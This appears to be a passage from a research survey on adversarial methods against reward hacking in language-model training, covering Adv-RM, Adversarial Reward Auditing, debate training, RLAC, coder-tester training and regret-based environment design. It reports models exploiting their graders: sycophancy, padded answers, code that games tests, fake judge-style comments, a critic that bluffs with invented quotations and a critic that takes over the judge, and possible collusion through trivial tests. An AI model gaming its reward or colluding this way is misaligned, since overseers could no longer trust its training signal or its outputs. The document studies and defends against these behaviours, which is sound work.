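Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace it with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for answers that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores very low. The attacker, a language model that trains by reinforcement learning, receives

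$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the attacker's answer, and $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's answers. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer scoring below $T(x)$ always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. Both reward models use the same scale, and the researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Above the threshold, lowering an answer's $R_2$ score by one point therefore adds as much reward as raising its $R_1$ score by at least eight points.

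A filter then selects answers for the training data. An answer passes if $R_1$ scores it above $T(x)$ and the gap $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's answers. Adv-RM treats every passing answer as bad, without human review. It pairs each one with an above-average answer from the starting policy and labels the starting policy's answer as better.

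The researchers checked this rule against a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gap between the two reward models barely correlated with quality on the starting policy's ordinary answers ($-0.05$), but the correlation was $-0.70$ on the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore informative when it is extreme, so Adv-RM uses it to collect examples instead of subtracting it from the policy's reward during ordinary training.

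Human judgments also mostly supported the rule. Four annotators compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, without knowing which method produced each one. The table shows the share of attacks in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotators thought was worse.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Policy trained for too long on the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
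| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The attacker began as a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest target was more than forty times its size. Each target had its own weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one rarely worked on another. The low figures in the last column suggest that an ordinary policy produces exploits slowly, since many of its high-scoring answers are still good.

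Every part of the attack contributed to its success. In a simulated test with a stricter definition of success, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. It succeeded 73% of the time without the filter, and only 16% of the time with equal weights on the two reward models. Without the threshold it never succeeded, presumably because the attacker could earn its reward by writing answers that both models scored low.

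### What the hardened reward model gained

To harden the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models, so it does not show whether the same method would repair the three larger models in the table.

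Ordinary policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. Their peak quality was only slightly higher in the simulated setting. The main benefit was that quality did not fall as soon after its peak, which makes the exact time to stop training less important.

Performance was best with about 1,000 pairs of attack data and fell when the researchers added more, probably because the attacker's answers were too similar to one another. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

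The failed third attack is weak evidence of general robustness, since it used the same method that had produced the training data. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM's strength with that of two older attacks that edit existing text, but did not test the hardened models against those attacks. The ordinary policies are a better test because they were trained to raise the reward model's score without reference to $R_2$, a different objective from the attacker's. They are also the opponents that a developer cares about most.

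Adv-RM misses bad answers that both reward models score highly, because the attacker loses reward for writing them and they never reach the training data. In the simulated experiments, the two models had learned from the same examples in a different order. The second reward model therefore provides information beyond the first one's scores, but not the trusted labels that Moya and colleagues' proofs require.

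### A detector inside the reward model

The reward model's final score may leave out information that the network has already computed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, or ARA, tries to recover it. In this method, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a small network, the Auditor, to read its internal activations. The Auditor estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. A policy called the Hacker trains at the same time, and its reward for an answer is

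$$R + \lambda \log A,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A KL penalty keeps its answers close to normal language. The logarithm is near zero when the Auditor is confident that an answer is good and falls steeply as the Auditor becomes suspicious, so the Hacker does best with answers that score highly and also escape detection.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its good examples are preferred answers from the original human comparisons, which the researchers also checked with a measure suited to each task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. ARA ranks them by

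$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the human-preferred one, as a multiple of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares two directions in the reward model's activations: from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. $C$ is close to 1 if they point the same way. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, the Hacker's answer looks like an unusually good one and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C$ is 0.1, $S$ is 1.8, and the answer becomes a bad example.

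These labels are informed guesses about quality, so the researchers compared them with labels from the task measures. Auditors trained on either set were about equally good at separating good answers from exploits. An Auditor trained with all of the Hacker's outputs labeled as bad was noticeably worse.

Several techniques keep the Hacker and the Auditor in balance. At first, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. Later, it updates only when the Hacker is evading it. A store of up to 1,000 past answers that fooled the Auditor keeps old exploits in its training data. The Hacker also trains against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors, so that it doesn't just adapt to the latest one.

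The second stage removes the Hacker and freezes the Auditor. An ordinary policy then trains on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the answer's score, $A$ is the probability the Auditor gives it, and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the Auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.2, the answer keeps only 4% of its score. Scores must be positive, because shrinking a suspicious answer's negative score would raise its reward.

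Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, in which the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees; needless length; and code that games its tests. These results are for one 8-billion-parameter model, and those for the other two models were similar.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gamed code | Code that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
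| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO without a defence | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The fourth row separates the effect of the Hacker's data from that of the Auditor. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's data reduced hacking more than Adv-RM did, which suggests that the Hacker found more relevant exploits. Keeping the Auditor as a separate check reduced hacking further. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its blind spot, which is that two reward models trained on similar data can share a preference for flattering answers.

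ARA still left more gamed code than the starting model produced (18.4% versus 3.8%). The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, and it may miss exploits that produce activations similar to those of the human-preferred answer.

The Auditor was worse at detecting kinds of hacking it had not seen in training, especially when code was involved. Detection was measured as the chance that the Auditor ranks a random good answer above a random exploit, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.82 on familiar kinds. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77, but those trained or tested on code, with a different kind for the other step, scored only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor trained on gamed code still reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, though one trained on sycophancy reduced it to 38.4%.

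They froze the Auditor in the second stage, arguing that it had already faced a Hacker trained to evade it and that an ordinary policy would put less pressure on it. The results in the table are consistent with this, but training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor would be a more demanding test.

### Attacks left out of training

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) mainly studied transfer to other attacks. They tested both reward models and the search-engine models that score how relevant a passage is to a query. Their attackers were search programs that repeatedly edit a text and keep the edits that raise its score, rather than a trained exploit-seeking policy.

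This makes it simple to decide which outputs are bad. The attacker starts with an answer marked as rejected in the preference data, and succeeds if small edits raise its score above that of the preferred answer. The edited answer still counts as the worse one because random typos or swapped words are unlikely to make it better than the preferred answer. In another attack, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

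During training, the researchers made one such edit to each text and penalized the model whenever the edited version outscored the original. They combined three types of edit with small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the words. They then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model for up to 512 steps. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

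| Attack | Used in training | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letter and word edits | Yes | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | No | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The combined training left out only the third attack, which took about 70% more steps against the hardened model but still succeeded almost every time. Training on one type of edit gave similarly uneven protection against the others. For example, a reward model trained only on gradient-guided swaps became much more resistant to simple edits but hardly more resistant to inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues conclude that no method they tried made a model perfectly robust to any attack.

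They also used hardened 8-billion-parameter reward models to train chatbots, which tests the reward models under a different optimization pressure from any of these edits. An LLM judge preferred the resulting chatbots' answers in about 46% of comparisons and those of chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The rest were ties. The chatbots trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from their starting model. The most strongly hardened reward model produced this improvement even though it was slightly worse than the unhardened one at predicting ordinary human preferences. A developer choosing between the two on that measure would therefore have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

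## Critics and test writers as opponents

Hardening a verifier changes its parameters so that it scores later outputs more accurately. An opponent can also help the verifier judge the current output by pointing out a mistake, naming a requirement the output may have missed, or writing a test it may fail. The verifier's parameters can then stay fixed, because the opponent adapts to the policy and supplies new evidence about the policy's current outputs. But false evidence may earn the opponent as much reward as true evidence, so each scheme needs some way to remove the incentive to produce false evidence.

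### Debate before a frozen judge

In debate training, two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward for persuading it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this as a defence against reward hacking. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The model plays two roles: as Alice it writes a solution, and as Bob it writes a critique of Alice's solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is correct.

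The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is $1-r$. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

The judge stays fixed during training, and the debate rewards don't depend on reference answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy and to train one comparison model. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer. Bob's role is to improve the training signal, so they don't mind if he sometimes argues for something false, as long as Alice's solutions get better.

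For comparison, the researchers trained Alice on the judge's verdicts without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments written to look like the judge's or Bob's, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was included, the judge's verdicts agreed with the reference answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

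Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 0.747 for debate, 0.726 for Alice alone and 0.773 for a model trained on the true answers. Debate's lead of two percentage points over Alice alone closed about 45% of the gap to the model trained on true answers. These figures come from four debate runs with slightly different settings, three runs of Alice alone and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty, because they count several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that debate's accuracy lasted, since a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

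Giving the judge an easier task did not have the same effect. When the judge saw two of Alice's solutions side by side and had to pick the better one, hacking set in sooner. When Alice had to number her steps and keep each one short, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

A judge may be so easy to exploit partly because the same trick works on many problems. Training on true answers produced a large gap between reward on the training problems and on new ones, while training on the judge's verdicts produced a much smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is specific to the question, whereas a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil a whole training run.

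Debate took longer to peak. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. They matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent to see whether it was still improving. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, and there was no clear cycling. The compared versions were close together in training, so this test could have missed a slow cycle.

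### How the critic takes over

Debate only worked because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and the judge sided with him on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This looks like disengagement, since Bob nearly always won.

Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. Bob did this to some extent even with a limit of 150 words. He used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held up. Most runs used a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions, while another prompt told him to make the strongest case against Alice. By the end of training he behaved the same way under both. The reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct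 solutions, because Bob gets no reward for persuading the judge that Alice is right. A drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

An alternative is to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers tested this with reference answers and a fixed Alice. Bob quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded him for his own verdict, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Bob could therefore recognize the errors, but the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard for him to change to train him well.

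*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game, run at about the same time, in which the critic did take over. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both roles on competition questions from the MATH dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. In a four-turn version, where it spoke last, it learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn.

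After the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the same thing happened more slowly. The solutions still kept improving. With the weaker judge, their final accuracy was between those of a model trained only on the judge's verdicts and a model trained on true answers. The judge presumably still rejected correct solutions slightly less often than wrong ones, which is enough for an algorithm like GRPO that compares attempts at the same problem. The results come from a single random seed.

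Wells and colleagues attribute the takeover to the critic speaking last and earning reward only when the judge rejects the solution. Google DeepMind's main experiment had both features but no takeover, so they can't fully explain it. The length of the critiques is a likelier explanation for the difference. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times Google DeepMind's limit, and Google DeepMind also saw a takeover when it set no limit. Google DeepMind's judge was probably also harder to persuade than the Llama model.

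Kenton and colleagues also point to the task. They think Wells and colleagues had to restrict the length of the Qwen model's reasoning because the model could already solve most of the MATH problems. On easy problems a critic finds few real errors, so false accusations may be its main way to win.

Another Google DeepMind experiment supports the idea that the judge matters. The researchers weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply did not help.

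### Critics that have not trained against the judge

A critic not trained in the game gives a cleaner test of whether critiques can help a weak judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared verdicts with and without such a critic on programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct answers and wrong ones.

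The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, which matters because training would reinforce those errors.

The successful pairs differed from the others in having critics that were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges that checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It began summarizing the critic's opinion instead of testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same researchers, describes the condition for success as a minimum level of capability in the judge. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations.

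These results don't contradict the critic takeovers, because nobody had rewarded these critics for winning. A critic with no practice against a judge hasn't learned which false claims the judge will believe. A reply is more useful when the critic has learned to bluff, which may also explain why further rounds of argument added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, while Alice's reply helped the weakened judge at Google DeepMind.

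If training can corrupt the critic, a developer might prefer to leave it fixed, but the evidence on whether this works is conflicting. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* that optimizing the policy against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimizing both players. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The optimization method may explain the difference. Best-of-$n$ selection only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, towards whatever the fixed critic fails to detect.

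### Critics whose claims face an outside check

In a debate, a judge decides whether to believe the critic. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an outside validator decides by testing one specific claim. The method is meant for outputs that must meet many requirements at once, such as a biography in which every fact should be true or a program that should handle every possible input.

Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$, written for prompt $s$, meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it does not. An output is fully correct only if the lowest value of $R$ over all requirements is 1. Searching for that lowest value would mean checking everything, so a critic $\pi_c$ proposes the requirement that the policy $\pi_g$ is most likely to have missed:

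$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big].$$

When the policy writes a biography, the critic picks out one fact that looks wrong, and the validator compares it with Wikipedia. If the fact appears in the biography and is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the critic gets nothing for a forceful but mistaken accusation. The formula matches the original goal only if the critic finds a failure whenever there is one. A real critic misses some, and the policy then gets full reward for a flawed output.

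An 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLAC to write eight-sentence biographies scored 0.889 on FactScore, which measures the share of facts that are correct. A method that checks every fact scored 0.867 and used 5.7 times as many checks, about 439,000 compared with RLAC's 77,000. But FactScore was also the validator during training, so the experiment can't show whether the policy learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes.

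The training needed reliable validation. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's score fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after it.

They also froze the critic while continuing to train the policy. The policy soon learned to avoid the errors this critic looked for, and about 81% of the facts it flagged were correct, compared with about 60% for a critic that kept training. The frozen critic still led to a slightly higher FactScore in the smaller model, 0.825 against 0.817, but the policy had partly learned to say less, and its biographies contained about 18 correct facts instead of 22.

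On programming problems, the critic proposes a test case instead of a fact. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for a frozen critic but stayed above 39% for a trained one. With the trained critic, the final policy solved 93.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic. RLAC averaged 56.6 over several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests, and used about a tenth as many training problems (2,000).

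### Coders against testers

Other researchers train a model to write sets of tests while a second model, or the same model in a second role, writes the programs. Each test consists of an input and the expected output. If the tester is rewarded whenever a program fails, it can write a wrong expected output so that correct programs fail. The usual remedy is a validity reward, which the tester earns only for tests that a correct program would pass.

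Checking validity requires trusted labels, which the schemes get from different places. UTRL trains two models against each other, one to write tests that catch bugs and the other to write programs that pass them. According to *RM-RF* (2026), UTRL's 3-billion-parameter tester outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that UTRL relies on reference programs during training. CURE also trains a coder and a tester together but needs no reference programs, because it uses tests already known to be correct.

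*ATGen* (2025) focuses on the tester. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the buggy programs, and the training set pairs 16,822 of them with their problems. The tester is rewarded equally for predicting the right output, exposing the bug and following the required format. A reference solution to each problem determines whether the predicted output is right.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train a separate coder and tester of the same size. Each training step goes as follows:

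1. The coder writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The tester reads the problem and a solution, and writes a set of five tests aimed at that solution.
3. A reference program checks the tests. A test is valid if it runs, does not repeat another test and predicts the right output. If only the predicted output is wrong, the reference program's output replaces it. The coder then still faces a fair test, but the tester gets no credit for validity.
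4. The solution runs on the new tests and on stored tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed.
5. GRPO updates both models.

Let $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{old}}$ be the shares of new and stored tests that the solution passes, and $V$ the share of the tester's tests that are valid. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{coder}} = \tfrac12\,(P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}), \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \tfrac12 V + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1).$$

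Suppose a solution passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The coder earns 0.6. The tester earns 0.4 for validity and 0.35 for difficulty, or 0.75 in total. The tester earns the most by writing valid tests that are harder than the stored ones.

The tester needed both parts of its reward. The researchers scored testers by multiplying the accuracy of their tests by the share of planted bugs that the tests caught. With the two parts of the reward weighted equally, a tester with 1.5 billion parameters scored 7.14. Without the reward for valid tests, training became unstable and the score was 3.94. With only that reward, the tester wrote trivial tests that did little to improve the coder.

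### Collusion between roles

Some earlier schemes trained one model to write both programs and tests, which takes less memory than training two. Wang and colleagues, who count CURE among these schemes, argue that sharing a model invites collusion. If the model can see the program it is testing, it can write deliberately easy tests, because what it gains as coder makes up for what it loses as tester.

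Code-A1's own rewards show how this could pay. When there are no stored tests, the coder earns $P_{\text{new}}$ and the tester earns $\tfrac12 V + \tfrac12(1 - P_{\text{new}})$. Together they earn

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V + \tfrac12 P_{\text{new}},$$

which is highest when every test is valid and the program passes them all. A single model trained to maximize this total would do best with trivial tests. Google DeepMind's debaters share one model too, but their rewards always add up to 1, so they have no joint gain from making the game easy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton caution that debaters which were already misaligned before training might still cooperate to fool the judge.

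Single-model schemes can prevent collusion by hiding the program from the tester, but the tests then become more generic. When Wang and colleagues hid the program from Code-A1's tester, the coder's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, dropped from 72.7% to 68.7%. Using separate models lets the tester see the program without being rewarded for the coder's success. The researchers' single-model comparison kept the program hidden, so it measures the harm from hiding the program but not how much collusion would occur if the tester could see it.

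The store of failed tests, called the Mistake Book, is meant to keep the coder from forgetting how to avoid old bugs. New failures go in, and a test comes out once the current solutions pass it, so the tester has to find a bug again if it later returns. Even so, in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, removing the store lowered the coder's average score over three benchmarks from 56.95% to 55.78%.

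The table shows these averages for each model size. All the training runs used the same kind of base model, and the single model wrote its tests without seeing the program.

| Parameters | Before training | Human-annotated tests | Single model, both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

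Wang and colleagues matched or slightly beat human-annotated tests, leading by only about a third of a point with the largest model. The tester improved more clearly. With 3 billion parameters, it scored 15.29, compared with 14.72 for an untrained model with 7 billion. But a single model in both roles reached 15.09, so most of this improvement didn't depend on separating the models.

The researchers also had a trained tester write a fixed set of tests, and used those tests to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coder from scratch. This coder averaged 56.75%, only 0.2 points below the coder trained against a changing tester. Most of the benefit over human-annotated tests therefore came from better tests, and little came from the tester continuing to adapt. The training lasted only 111 steps, about three passes through the problems, which gave the coder little time to find weaknesses in a fixed set.

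## Environments that adapt to the policy

In unsupervised environment design, the policy's opponent is a program called the generator, which chooses the problem itself, whereas a test writer makes a fixed problem harder to pass. The developer supplies an environment with adjustable parts, such as a maze whose walls can be placed anywhere, and the generator picks the settings while the policy trains. The environment's checker stays the same and rewards the policy for, say, reaching the goal. The resulting tasks depend heavily on what the generator is rewarded for.

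### Why the generator should maximize regret

If the generator is rewarded when the policy scores badly, it can win by walling off the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies and two tasks, one solvable and one not. We can think of one policy as staying still and the other as trying, losing a point when it fails.

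| Policy | Reward on solvable task | Reward on unsolvable task | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tries | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a generator that minimizes the policy's reward can choose between two tasks, one unsolvable and one where trying earns 100. If the policy tries, the generator gives it the unsolvable task. Training then favors staying still, because that is the only way the policy can improve its reward.

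Regret compares the policy's reward with what was achievable on the same task:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

Here $U$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ the task and $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for that task. Staying still has a regret of 100 on the solvable task and 0 on the unsolvable one, so a generator that maximizes regret proposes the solvable task. Against the policy that tries, the generator can gain only the single point that a failed attempt costs. A minimax regret policy is one whose highest regret over all tasks is as low as possible,

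$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta),$$

and of these two policies it is the one that tries.

Choosing tasks at random has a different weakness: it can favor a policy that fails a task completely. In another of Dennis and colleagues' examples, one policy scores 75 on each of five tasks, while a second scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. Random tasks favor the second policy because its average is higher, 80 against 75, but its highest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the first.

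Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose rewards divide into successes and failures, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds on every task that has a solution, then every minimax regret policy does too.

### PAIRED

Computing regret requires the best policy for each task, which nobody has. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second policy as a substitute. The protagonist is the policy that the developer wants, and the antagonist is the one it is compared with. Each round has four steps:

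1. The generator builds a task.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The generator and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the protagonist trains to lower it.

The generator gains nothing from an unsolvable maze, because both players score zero. If the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores higher on easier tasks, so the generator does best by choosing the easiest task that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that task, the generator has to find a harder one.

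Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on human-designed mazes. On one, Labyrinth, the PAIRED policy succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a policy trained against a reward-minimizing generator and none for one trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, the PAIRED policy succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two in 0%. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the reward-minimizing opponent drove the policy's reward to zero once the researchers stopped limiting the opponent's strength, a clear case of disengagement.

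PAIRED can also disengage if training starts badly. In one version, the generator filled in the maze grid one square at a time. The longest paths the policy learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version the researchers adopted. They suspect the untrained generator produced too many impossible mazes, on which neither player could learn and regret stayed at zero. Regret removes the incentive to build impossible tasks, but it doesn't help the generator find solvable ones.

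In theory, the protagonist is a minimax regret policy if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist have jointly found their best response. If they haven't coordinated, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which means little when the antagonist is weak. The proof doesn't show that training reaches any equilibrium.

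### Selecting and editing tasks

PAIRED's generator is a neural network trained in small gradient steps, so it adapts slowly. It can also exploit accidental differences between the two players. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing simulation, PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

They developed an alternative that needs no learned generator. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws tasks at random and stores the ones from which the policy seems to have most to learn, much as an opponent pool stores past opponents. Robust PLR, their improved version, decides at random before each episode whether to explore or replay:

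- When it explores, it draws a new task and lets the policy attempt it, but only to estimate regret. The policy does not train on the attempt. The task enters the store if its estimated regret is high enough.
- When it replays, it picks a task from the store, favoring those with high estimated regret. The policy trains on the attempt, and the task gets a new estimate.

The original PLR also trained the policy on the newly drawn tasks. Jiang and colleagues show that this weakens the guarantee. If a share $p$ of training uses regret-maximizing tasks and the rest uses random ones, the policy at equilibrium comes within

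$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

of the lowest possible worst-case regret, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 90% of training uses replayed tasks, the policy is within 0.2 of the optimum. At 50% the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Discarding the random attempts makes $p$ equal to 1 and closes the gap. Although it trains on less data, robust PLR did better than both PLR and PAIRED on human-designed mazes and on copies of Formula 1 tracks.

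When there are many possible settings, drawing them at random rarely produces intricate tasks. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step to robust PLR. ACCEL makes small random changes to stored tasks, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. Many small edits can turn an empty room into a complicated maze.

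### What went wrong with regret

By 2023 the leading methods selected or edited tasks instead of learning to generate them. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta and colleagues identified and corrected several causes of PAIRED's worse performance in practice, after which it matched or beat the selection methods. PAIRED's early results therefore understate what a learned generator can do, though training one well took considerable work.

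All of these methods also depend on estimates of regret. One estimate that Jiang and colleagues used is the highest reward the policy has earned on a task minus the reward it is predicted to earn. If the policy has never solved the task, the highest reward is zero, so the estimate can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. Rutherford and colleagues reported in *No Regrets* (2024) that the usual estimates correlated more closely with the policy's success rate than with regret. As a result, policies spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered.

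Rutherford and colleagues score a task by its learnability instead. If the policy solves the task with probability $p$, the score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. This score is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and GRPO gets no signal when that variance is zero.

Even a perfect estimate of regret can lead the generator to choose unhelpful tasks. Suppose a maze hides its goal to the left or the right, and the policy can't tell which. For each version there is a policy that always succeeds, but a single policy that faces both can succeed only half the time on average. Its regret can't fall to zero on both, however long it trains. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), Beukman and colleagues use the term regret stagnation for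 what happens next. The generator keeps proposing tasks on which regret can't fall further, so the policy gets no practice on others where it could still improve. Their solution is to look for a policy that keeps the same worst-case regret and also does well on the remaining tasks.

### A convergence guarantee

The older guarantees describe an equilibrium without showing how to get there. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one, because both its generator and its policies are neural networks and little is known about when such games converge. They make the generator's side simpler. Their method, NCC, uses a fixed list of tasks $\Lambda$, and the generator only chooses the probability of drawing each one. With $x$ for the policy's parameters, $y$ for the list of probabilities and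 $\mathbf{s}$ for the list of regrets, the game is

$$\min_{x}\,\max_{y}\; y^\top \mathbf{s}(\pi_x,\Lambda) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(y).$$

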